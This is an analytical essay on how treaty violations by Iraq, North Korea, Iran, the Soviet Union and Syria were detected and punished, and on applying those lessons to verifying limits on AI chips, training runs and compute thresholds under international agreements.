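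The Board has made such findings against six countries: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2005 and 2025) and Syria (2011). Romania's new government had reported the old dictatorship's violations, and Libya had already volunteered to give up its programme, so the Board reported both cases to the Security Council for information only. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding. This leniency encourages governments to confess, but it also shows them that a finding depends partly on their alliances.

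The chemical weapons treaty works in much the same way, with the UN Security Council as the last resort. The OPCW's Executive Council can ask a government to correct a violation by a deadline. If the government doesn't, the conference of all members can suspend its voting rights or recommend collective measures, and can take grave cases to the United Nations.

### Iraq before 1991

In June 1981 Israel bombed a reactor under construction at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Two years later the IAEA complained that Iraq had been "abiding by its safeguards obligations", and that the inspections planned for the reactor would have been more than adequate to detect diversion. That may well have been true of the reactor, but by then Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium. Its main method was to separate the isotopes with large electromagnets, as the United States had done during the Second World War.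 Other countries had long since abandoned this method as too expensive, and few people outside Iraq were looking for it.

Iraq did some of the work at Tuwaitha itself, close to the buildings that IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year, but the inspectors had no routine right to inspect the neighbouring buildings. Patrick Roberts writes in his 2012 study of the IAEA that the agency had interpreted its duty as checking the nuclear material and plants that a government declared. Until Iraq, the agency had not taken seriously the idea that a government could accept inspections and hide other plants.

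After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to turn highly enriched reactor fuel, which was under safeguards, into a single bomb. Inspectors checked the fuel in November and found it all there. Iraq would have had to take the fuel and make the bomb before the next visit, about six months later. An American-led coalition interrupted the work when it began bombing Iraq in January 1991.

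The ceasefire terms gave inspectors far wider rights than safeguards did. In June 1991, with help from defectors and American intelligence, a team caught up with a convoy of trucks removing the separation equipment. The inspectors had already taken photographs when Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The programme had stayed hidden for about ten years.

Iraq was punished heavily. Inspectors destroyed its nuclear plants, and UN sanctions, first imposed over its invasion of Kuwait, lasted until 2003. But this happened because Iraq had lost a war fought over Kuwait, not over its nuclear program. Brad Roberts argues that governments would not have agreed on such harsh terms if arms control treaties had not existed. He may be right, but if Iraq had stayed out of Kuwait, the inspectors would probably have gone on visiting the declared buildings at Tuwaitha.

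### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors begin work until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the equipment to check the declaration.

Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 about every 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which restarts the clock. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is about

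2^(t/14.3) − 1

This comes to 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated its plutonium only once, all the samples should have given the same date, but they pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. So North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had declared, though the samples couldn't show how much more. American satellite images also showed two hidden sites where it seemed to have stored the waste.

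The IAEA asked for a special inspection of the two sites in February 1993, nine months after the declaration. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider but did not threaten any penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors take measurements that could have shown how much plutonium was missing.

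American negotiators then offered a deal, the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea would freeze its reactor and separation plant, with inspectors watching, in return for fuel oil and two new reactors less suited to making bombs. Brad Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States, said the threat of sanctions was instrumental. The plutonium freeze lasted eight years and collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. The Security Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, after North Korea tested a bomb.

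Sanctions on North Korea are now severe, but it keeps building nuclear facilities. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the agency's Board in November 2026 that a new extension to the enrichment plant at Yongbyon was complete on the outside, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*. He called the programme a clear violation of UN Security Council resolutions.

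Inspectors caught North Korea's violation in less than a year. Other governments then took more than thirteen years to impose a penalty, and by then North Korea had nuclear weapons. They delayed partly because a war could have destroyed Seoul and partly because China didn't want its neighbour to collapse.

### How Iraq changed the search for hidden plants

The discoveries in Iraq led the IAEA to start Programme 93+2, a reform planned to take two years from 1993. Some of the changes relied on powers the agency already had. Inspectors began taking environmental samples at declared plants, and analysts began using satellite images and information from other governments.

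An inspector takes an environmental sample by wiping a surface with a cotton cloth. A laboratory then looks for particles of uranium or plutonium, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measures the isotopes in each. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, so a particle that contains 20% has been enriched. Such particles spread easily and are very hard to clean up completely, so a sample can reveal work that finished years earlier. In 2008 inspectors found particles of processed uranium at a site in Syria where Israel had bombed a suspected reactor, even though Syria had razed the building and covered the ground.

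The samples are less good at showing where a particle came from. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which Iran blamed on second-hand equipment. Much of that equipment had come from Pakistan, and the IAEA eventually agreed that it explained most of the particles. Sampling also requires inspectors to know which building to test.

Wider access needed new legal authority, which the Board approved in 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol. A government that adopts it must report its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of nuclear equipment, and every building on a nuclear site, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can check these places with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. The host can use managed access to protect secrets.

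The extra information helps because a secret enrichment plant needs people and parts from outside the plant. If a factory declares making 5,000 centrifuge rotors and the declared plants hold 3,000, inspectors can ask where the other 2,000 went, even if they don't know about a hidden plant. A government can avoid this by hiding the factory too, but then more people know the secret and more suppliers may reveal it.

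VERTIC (2011), a British research group on verification, argues that the IAEA is substantially less able to detect undeclared work without the protocol. This seems right, but there is little direct evidence of how much the protocol adds. South Korea's confession is the best evidence, because it came as the government was preparing its first declarations under the protocol. No public case shows inspectors using the protocol to find a secret weapons programme that nobody had told them about. Rockwood (2018), in *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol*, surveyed 20 governments and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, about their experience with it. Such a survey is a good way to learn how much of a burden the protocol places on governments, but it can't measure the chance of finding a hidden plant.

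The protocol is also voluntary, and inspectors use it sparingly. By 2012, 115 of the 181 countries with safeguards agreements had brought it into force, according to Patrick Roberts. In 2010 inspectors made 142 visits under its access rules, little more than one per country, compared with 1,750 ordinary inspections. The IAEA relies more on information it can collect from Vienna. In 2025 it acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

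### Iran from 2002 to the 2025 strikes

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Foreign intelligence services may have known already. Iran wasn't yet obliged to declare Natanz, because the rules it followed at the time required it to report a new plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material. But inspectors who followed up found that Iran had concealed enrichment research and uranium imports since the mid-1980s.

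The Board took until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating a suspension of enrichment and didn't want the talks to collapse. It reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the first UN sanctions followed that December. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran's heaviest economic losses came in 2012, when American and European sanctions roughly halved its oil exports.

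In 2015, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, to keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched uranium, and to apply the Additional Protocol. American officials estimated that these commitments lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

The deal also prevented Iran's allies from using a Security Council veto to shield it from sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Diplomats called this "snapback".

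The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. President Trump wanted a tougher agreement that also covered Iran's missiles. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began enriching uranium to 60%. The American withdrawal showed Iran that sanctions could return even if it complied. Like a false alarm, this weakens deterrence by reducing the benefit of complying.

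Inspectors had also found traces of uranium at two undeclared places, Varamin and Turquzabad. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Criticizes Western Powers for Lack of Support to Iran's Mission* quotes Grossi asking, "Where is the nuclear material?" Western governments showed the sort of restraint Iklé had predicted. The newspaper reports that they were avoiding a confrontation at the Board, and that the United States was being cautious until it had completed a deal to free American prisoners.

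On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked the next day, and American bombers later struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear site at Isfahan. During the attacks, Grossi warned in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the conflict could bring down the whole non-proliferation regime. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, and the UN sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China said the move had no legal force. Snapback prevented them from vetoing the sanctions, but it couldn't make these two large trading partners enforce them.

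### What the strikes did to inspection

The IAEA regularly measured Iran's enriched uranium until the war. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), and it can't establish how much there is now or where it is. The 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's guideline calls for checking such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 the agency had not checked it for 17 months.

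Access has hardly improved. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many of the undamaged plants. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In November 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) described the Bushehr power reactor as the only plant inspected since the first war. The two accounts conflict unless the newspaper meant inspections since the second war. According to both, nobody has inspected the bombed sites.

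In June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on the day the first strikes began, but had to cancel. The IAEA now says it doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

Iran says that talks on inspections can't proceed while the American president is threatening its nuclear sites. It has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and has stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these objections come from a government hiding a weapons programme or from one that fears inspectors' reports might help target further air strikes.

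In June 2026 the Board demanded that Iran give access and account for the uranium, but it did not refer Iran to the Security Council (Ynetnews, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). In October Grossi appeared in person at a Council meeting to ask for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran has already suffered sanctions and two bombing campaigns, so another referral would be a weak threat.

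The strikes destroyed much of Iran's nuclear programme, which may have delayed a bomb by more than any inspection could. They also caused the IAEA to lose track of Iran's uranium, the material that matters most. If the uranium survived and Iran still has a small enrichment plant, inspectors may be unable to give other governments any warning.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that worked with the army on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

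The first public sign came in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States demanded an explanation in 1980, but some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible, and nobody had the right to inspect the site.

The Reagan administration made the argument harder to win by also accusing the Soviet Union and its allies of spreading poison in Southeast Asia, where witnesses had described "yellow rain". Several scientists thought the yellow spots were bee droppings. Brad Roberts writes that the episode led many of America's friends to doubt that the administration could keep the evidence straight. He adds that those governments may have found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it.

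Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, provided proof when he defected to Britain in October 1989, by which time the programme had been running for about 16 years. The British and American governments raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev in private, because they wanted his help in ending the Cold War and didn't want to weaken him at home. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended in the mid-1990s and never included the Russian military laboratories.

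The Soviet Union went almost unpunished for the largest known violation of an arms control treaty. Other governments couldn't prove the violation for years, and once they could, they had more important requests to make of the Soviet government.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria was outside the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013, so its stockpile did not violate that treaty. In August 2013 its army killed hundreds of people with sarin in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened airstrikes, and Russia brokered a deal under which Syria joined the convention and gave up its weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had carried the most dangerous of them out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war. Few disarmament operations have removed so much so quickly, and this one required a credible threat of force to get started.

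OPCW experts found gaps in Syria's declaration within months, and Syria kept changing its account. It also went on using chemical weapons, mostly chlorine dropped from helicopters. Chlorine is legal to own, so there was no stockpile to find. In April 2017, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for that attack and several others. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in late 2017, and the OPCW's members responded by giving the organisation the power to name culprits. In April 2021, eight years after Syria joined, they voted 87 to 15 to suspend its voting rights. That penalty can't have troubled a government that had gassed its own towns. The United States bombed Syrian bases and laboratories in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. The strikes destroyed some aircraft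 and buildings but didn't threaten Bashar al-Assad's rule.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors search, and their searches confirmed the hidden munitions in 2026.

### Missed violations and unpunished ones

| Case | What exposed it | Time hidden | Main cost to the violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, secret enrichment | Defeat in war, then defectors and inspectors | About 10 years | Destruction of its plants, sanctions until 2003 |
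| North Korea, undeclared plutonium | Inspectors' samples | Months after its declaration | No UN nuclear sanctions until 2006 |
| Iran, enrichment research | Exile group, then inspectors | About 17 years | Sanctions from 2006, strikes in 2025 and 2026 |
| Soviet Union, germ weapons | Defector | About 16 years | Almost none |
| Syria, retained chemical weapons | Inspectors' doubts, then a change of government | Doubts within months, munitions found after more than 10 years | Lost voting rights, limited airstrikes |

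Detection failed in Iraq, the Soviet Union and, before 2002, Iran. In each case the violation lay outside what inspectors were entitled to see, so more visits to the declared plants would not have helped. Patrick Roberts reaches a similar conclusion from the IAEA's four most prominent nuclear cases. The agency appeared to be meeting its formal deadlines in all four, but North Korea's violation was the only one it detected on its own.

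The three long-hidden programmes give a very rough estimate of the chance that a secret programme is exposed. They ran for a combined 43 years or so before somebody exposed them, which is one exposure for every 14 years, or about 7% a year. At that rate, a secret programme has nearly an even chance of lasting ten years. The true rate could be lower, because the estimate leaves out programmes that nobody has discovered. It could also be higher now, since satellite images are cheap and the IAEA looks for undeclared sites.

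In North Korea and Syria, and in Iran after 2002, the response was weaker than the detection. Inspectors raised well-founded doubts early, but other governments disagreed about what to do or had other priorities. Brad Roberts suggests that this happens so often in treaties with many members because cheating threatens the cheater's neighbours much more than it threatens everyone else. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's plutonium, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq. During the Cold War the United States could decide alone how to answer Soviet cheating, whereas responding to cheating on a large treaty requires a coalition that includes many governments with nothing at stake.

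Slow responses also make detection worse. Officials have less reason to share secret intelligence, or to press for a special inspection, if they expect the case to end in only a statement of concern.

### Does inspection deter?

These cases are all failures of deterrence, so they can't show how often deterrence works. A government that considered building a bomb but decided that inspectors would catch it leaves at most a few papers in a closed archive.

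*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, sets out the case made by the NPT's supporters. They argue that only North Korea has left the treaty, and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to it and its safeguards. The second claim needs a caveat, because American intelligence thought in the 1990s that North Korea might already have one or two bombs. Still, the record is impressive for a treaty with about 190 members. Supporters attribute it partly to the information that inspections provide, which makes cheating riskier, and partly to domestic politics.

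The treaty's record would look good even if the treaty did nothing, because governments choose whether to join. Imagine 180 countries, of which 20 want a bomb so much that no treaty would stop them. Ten of those 20 stay out, and every other country joins. If all 20 then start weapons programmes, the rate is 100% among the ten outsiders and about 6% among the 170 members. The treaty would seem to have greatly reduced the risk, even though it hadn't changed any government's decision to seek a bomb.

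Political scientists have tried to separate the two effects statistically. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 such studies and examines whether the data can answer the question. The studies usually record whether each country had a weapons programme in each year since the 1940s, then estimate how the odds change with treaty membership, wealth, industrial capacity and dangerous rivals. Using this method in 2007, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that members were less likely to start a weapons programme, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation across the world as a whole. This is roughly what one would expect if the countries that joined were mostly those already willing to forgo weapons, although it doesn't prove that.

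Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu dealt with the sorting more directly in 2016. They used each government's record with other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to accept such commitments, and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty restrains governments, but it uses past treaty behaviour as a proxy for wanting a bomb. A government could readily sign treaties on trade and human rights and still want a bomb because its neighbour has one.

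Three features of the data limit any such study. Only a couple of dozen countries have seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so reclassifying two or three of them can change the result. Almost every country has now joined the treaty, which leaves few outsiders to compare. Some governments joined because they had already given up pursuing a bomb. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, and then signed the treaty in 1991. In the statistics, it looks like a country that stopped wanting a bomb at about the time it joined.

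Even an unbiased estimate of the treaty's effect would not isolate the effect of inspections, because members also get access to nuclear trade, and many have an American promise of protection that depends on their staying non-nuclear. To isolate it, a researcher would want to compare countries whose levels of inspection differ for reasons unrelated to their intentions. Comparing countries with and without the Additional Protocol doesn't meet this condition, because governments chose whether to adopt it and their intentions may have influenced that choice.

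The evidence on punishment is better. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that sanctions have rarely stopped a weapons programme under way because the threat of them deters the countries they would hurt most from starting one. In the late 1970s, Congress made American sanctions against proliferators much more likely. After that, countries that depended on the United States for trade or protection were less likely to start weapons programmes. The countries that still started them were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, and sanctions failed to stop them. Miller's statistics also rest on few cases, but he shows how American pressure led Taiwan to give up its programme.

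His argument fits Iklé's distinction between cautious and adventurous violators. It also means the cases in the table are a poor guide to how other governments would behave, because North Korea and Saddam Hussein's Iraq were almost as indifferent to sanctions as a government can be.

*Conventional arms control agreements in Europe* examines 22 agreements since the First World War and looks for combinations of conditions that go with success. The four conditions are great-power rivalry, limits on national forces, demilitarised areas, and delegation of some of the work to an outside body. The study doesn't include the chance of getting caught as a condition, so it can't show whether better inspection would have saved the agreements that failed.

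The most direct sign that inspections change behaviour is where governments have chosen to cheat. Iraq had highly enriched reactor fuel under safeguards throughout the 1980s. It left the fuel alone until it had invaded Kuwait and was expecting a war, and spent heavily on a parallel industry instead. Iran also did its secret enrichment work away from the plants it had declared. It's hard to see why either would have gone to such trouble if it had thought the inspectors were easy to fool.

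## Setting detection goals for AI chips and training runs

The IAEA plans its inspections around an amount of nuclear material and a deadline for detecting that it is missing. An AI agreement would need both, but governments would first have to decide what the amount should measure, because AI chips, unlike eight kilograms of plutonium, are a concern only if someone runs a forbidden job on them for long enough.

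### Chips, runs, models or research

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, say that inspectors would have to detect data centres that break agreed limits and training runs that do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also consider testing what finished models can do. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research as well. (Barnett, Scher and Thiergart wrote from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which wants a halt to the development of more advanced AI.)

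Chips are the easiest of these to check because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. But counting chips doesn't show how people use them, and most uses are lawful.

A limit on the size of a training run targets the danger more directly, but size is still only a stand-in for risk. Scher and Thiergart use such a limit because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write a verifiable rule about safety itself.

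Tests of a finished model are the most direct check for danger, but they can happen only after its weights exist. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, and doubts that a government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. Inspectors would also need to be sure that they were testing the right model, and the science of such tests is immature.

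Research is the hardest to verify. Few people can advance the field, and inspectors could interview them regularly, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret project unnoticed. This safeguard stops working once AI systems can do the research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify limits on the risks from automated research.

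| What to verify | What inspectors could check | When a warning comes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Number and location | Before training | The same chips do lawful work |
| One training run | Chip time used | During training | Later methods need less computation |
| Model capability | Test results | After training | A government may hold back its best model |
| Research | Staff, laboratories, projects | Before training | Ideas leave few physical traces |

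Chips and training runs together look like the best basis for an agreement, because inspectors can count the chips and calculate how much computation they could have done. In Plan A, a scenario about an American-Chinese agreement, the research group AI Futures Project relies more on restricting algorithms, but it concedes in *Additional research for Plan A* that limiting computing power instead would be easier to enforce. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

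### From an amount of computing to a deadline

No amount of computing marks the point where a model becomes dangerous, because a little more training computation usually makes a model only a little better. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), decline to give an exact figure for "large-scale" computing because it "could misleadingly suggest that a specific quantity is known to be especially significant". The objection is fair, but the nuclear figures are also partly conventions, and inspectors can work with a somewhat arbitrary number as long as it stays roughly right.

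Take a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, about what the most powerful models of 2024 needed, according to Wasil and colleagues. An H100 chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second does about 1.26 × 10²² in a year, so the run takes about 800 chip-years. The time it takes is

T = C / (n × r)

where C is the size of the run in FLOP, n is the number of chips and r is the useful FLOP per second from each.

| H100 chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
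|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The closest equivalent to a significant quantity is therefore an amount of chip time. A limit on the number of chips means little without a deadline, because 800 chips can do about as much computing in a year as 10,000 can in a month.

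Inspectors would have more warning if a government had to build a data centre before starting a training run. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre at 12 months, and the fastest completed construction of a data centre for leading models at about four months. But a worst case like the IAEA's would assume that the government already had a working data centre full of chips, so inspectors would have only the length of the training run in which to detect it.

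### How often inspectors must look

If a forbidden run takes 29 days on 10,000 chips and other governments need ten days to act on a report of it, inspectors have to find it within 19 days of its start. Inspectors who keep to a known schedule have to visit at least every 19 days. If they visit at random, an average of one visit every nine days gives about a 90% chance of arriving in time, and one every 28 days gives about 50%. These figures assume that inspectors recognise the run when they see it.

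The deadline also depends on how well the violator uses its chips. The notes to a draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article V Chip Consolidation*, assume a faster, less precise number format and 50% efficiency, which gives about 2.5 times as much useful work per chip. At that speed, the 29-day run takes 12 days, and inspectors have two days to find it. An inspectorate that planned for the worst case, as the IAEA does, would need people or equipment on site all the time. If the violator had 100,000 chips, the inspectorate would need that constant presence even at the slower speed.

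Visits can also miss a training run, because a developer can save it half-finished, clear the chips before inspectors arrive, and resume after they leave. So inspectors would also need records of what the chips did between visits, similar to the accounting records a nuclear plant keeps. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre logs its jobs, inspectors check the log, and the operator then argues that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

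Accounting for chip time runs into the same problem as accounting for material at a large reprocessing plant. Inspectors at a data centre with 100,000 H100s must account for 100,000 chip-years every year, and the forbidden run needs only 800. If they can explain 99% of the chip time, the remaining 1,000 chip-years are enough for a violation. Baker and colleagues warn that a small fraction of all AI computing could fall within the margin of error. Raising the limit to 10²⁶ FLOP would allow inspectors to miss almost 8% of the chip time, but it would also permit much larger runs.

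### Why a fixed threshold weakens

The IAEA still uses the significant quantities it adopted in the 1970s. A limit on training computation would go out of date much faster, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Barnett collects estimates of this saving that range from 3 to 60 times a year. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 H100s for 29 days now, the same 29-day run would later need:

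| Yearly saving | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3,300 chips | 1,100 chips | 370 chips |
| 6 times | 1,700 chips | 280 chips | 46 chips |
| 60 times | 170 chips | 3 chips | 1 chip, for about 32 hours |

To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to halve the limit as often as every two months or as rarely as every seven or eight, depending on the estimate, and monitor ever smaller clusters. Barnett thinks controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

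There is some reason to doubt the highest estimate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the combined yearly growth from better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms at about 10 times, which leaves a little under 3 times for algorithms, though it also cites an estimate of 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of models that reached similar capability with different amounts of computation, and its results vary widely. It warns that a careless version of its method could annualise a fivefold gain in a single month into an improvement of 5¹² times a year. Such absurd rates can easily arise when the comparison uses only a few models released close together.

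The saving may also be much smaller for small clusters, which are the easiest to hide. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many improvements work mainly at large scale. Developers with the most computing power improved their efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while small developers gained far less. If that holds, researchers could also struggle to find such improvements without large runs, so a limit on computing might slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it.

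*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers the less comforting explanation that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. Under a long-lasting limit, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Nobody has yet observed the leading developers working under such a limit, so a treaty should require frequent reviews of the threshold rather than rely on the slower rate.

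### Getting more from a permitted model

A developer can also stay below the limit by splitting the work. If the rule counts each run separately, two runs of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the same model are both legal, though together they exceed 10²⁵. The rule therefore has to count all the computation that has gone into a model's weights. Even then, a government could start from a published model that someone else trained and add another 10²⁴ FLOP of training, which takes 10,000 H100s only three days.

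A developer can also spend more computation on each answer, by having the model reason at greater length or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much computation per answer. Pistillo and Villalobos give figures of roughly the same order in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every regime it compared sets its threshold by training computation and that none imposes a duty tied to inference.

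The extra computation does limit how widely a violator could use such a model. Suppose the model has 90 billion parameters and an ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens long. At about two operations per parameter for each token, the answer takes an H100 half a second. With 10,000 times as much computation, it takes 75 minutes. A government that wanted millions of such answers would need a large data centre, which Barnett suggests inspectors may already be watching. But 16 H100s could produce about 300 of them a day, which may be enough to design a weapon or a better training method.

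Ord suggests repairing the threshold by setting two limits. One, say 10²⁶ FLOP, would apply to every model's initial training. A lower one, say 10²⁴ FLOP, would apply to models with further training that lets them benefit from long reasoning. This seems worth doing, although inspectors would have to know what kind of training took place as well as how much.

### A pause with a clock

Even if governments choose the right threshold, the time they have to respond to a violation may shrink. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a 36-month pause agreed by two countries. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research. Both also keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. One country, the follower, starts six months behind the other.

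If the follower cheats, it advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader already knows. In the model, borrowed knowledge provides 81% of its progress at first but less as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that is standing still. The visible gap between the two countries does not change during the pause, but the follower gains more chips for its own research. It would need only 8.6 months to catch up if it started cheating after one year, and 5.7 months after two.

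Inspectors turn up evidence of cheating at an average rate of m findings a month. The leader has w months in which a finding is still useful, and the chance of at least one in that time is

P = 1 − e^(−mw)

Gan gives each country the same four payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances and the other doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

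A country's payoff is the value of what it has if there is no catastrophe, multiplied by the chance of avoiding one, minus the cost of developing AI or pausing. Survival is worth 1. Full strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally if both pause or both develop AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one develops AI, and 40% if both do.

If inspectors catch a violator in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. The violator stands to gain 0.7 over compliance if it succeeds and to lose 1.5 if caught. By the deterrence condition, the necessary detection probability is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%. Solving for the rate gives a minimum of

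m = ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

At the start, w is 12 months, so inspectors need about 0.032 findings a month. Four independent inspections a year would be enough if each had a 10% chance of finding the violation.

Monitoring that produces m findings a month reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. Neither country will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month.

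| Months into the pause | Time to respond (months) | Minimum findings per month | Cost to each country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

After month 18.9, when the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, inspections could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, after which the planned restart would come before a cheat could catch up. If it cost twice as much, the agreement couldn't start. With a two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme, the agreement would end earlier, at month 10.9.

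Compute growth raises the minimum but does not change the maximum, because Gan holds the payoffs and the cost of monitoring constant. In practice the maximum might well fall, since inspectors would have more chips to check every year.

Countries that are closer together in AI development have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so no agreement can start at the original monitoring cost. But if both countries also agree to do the same safety research, cooperation becomes safer and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

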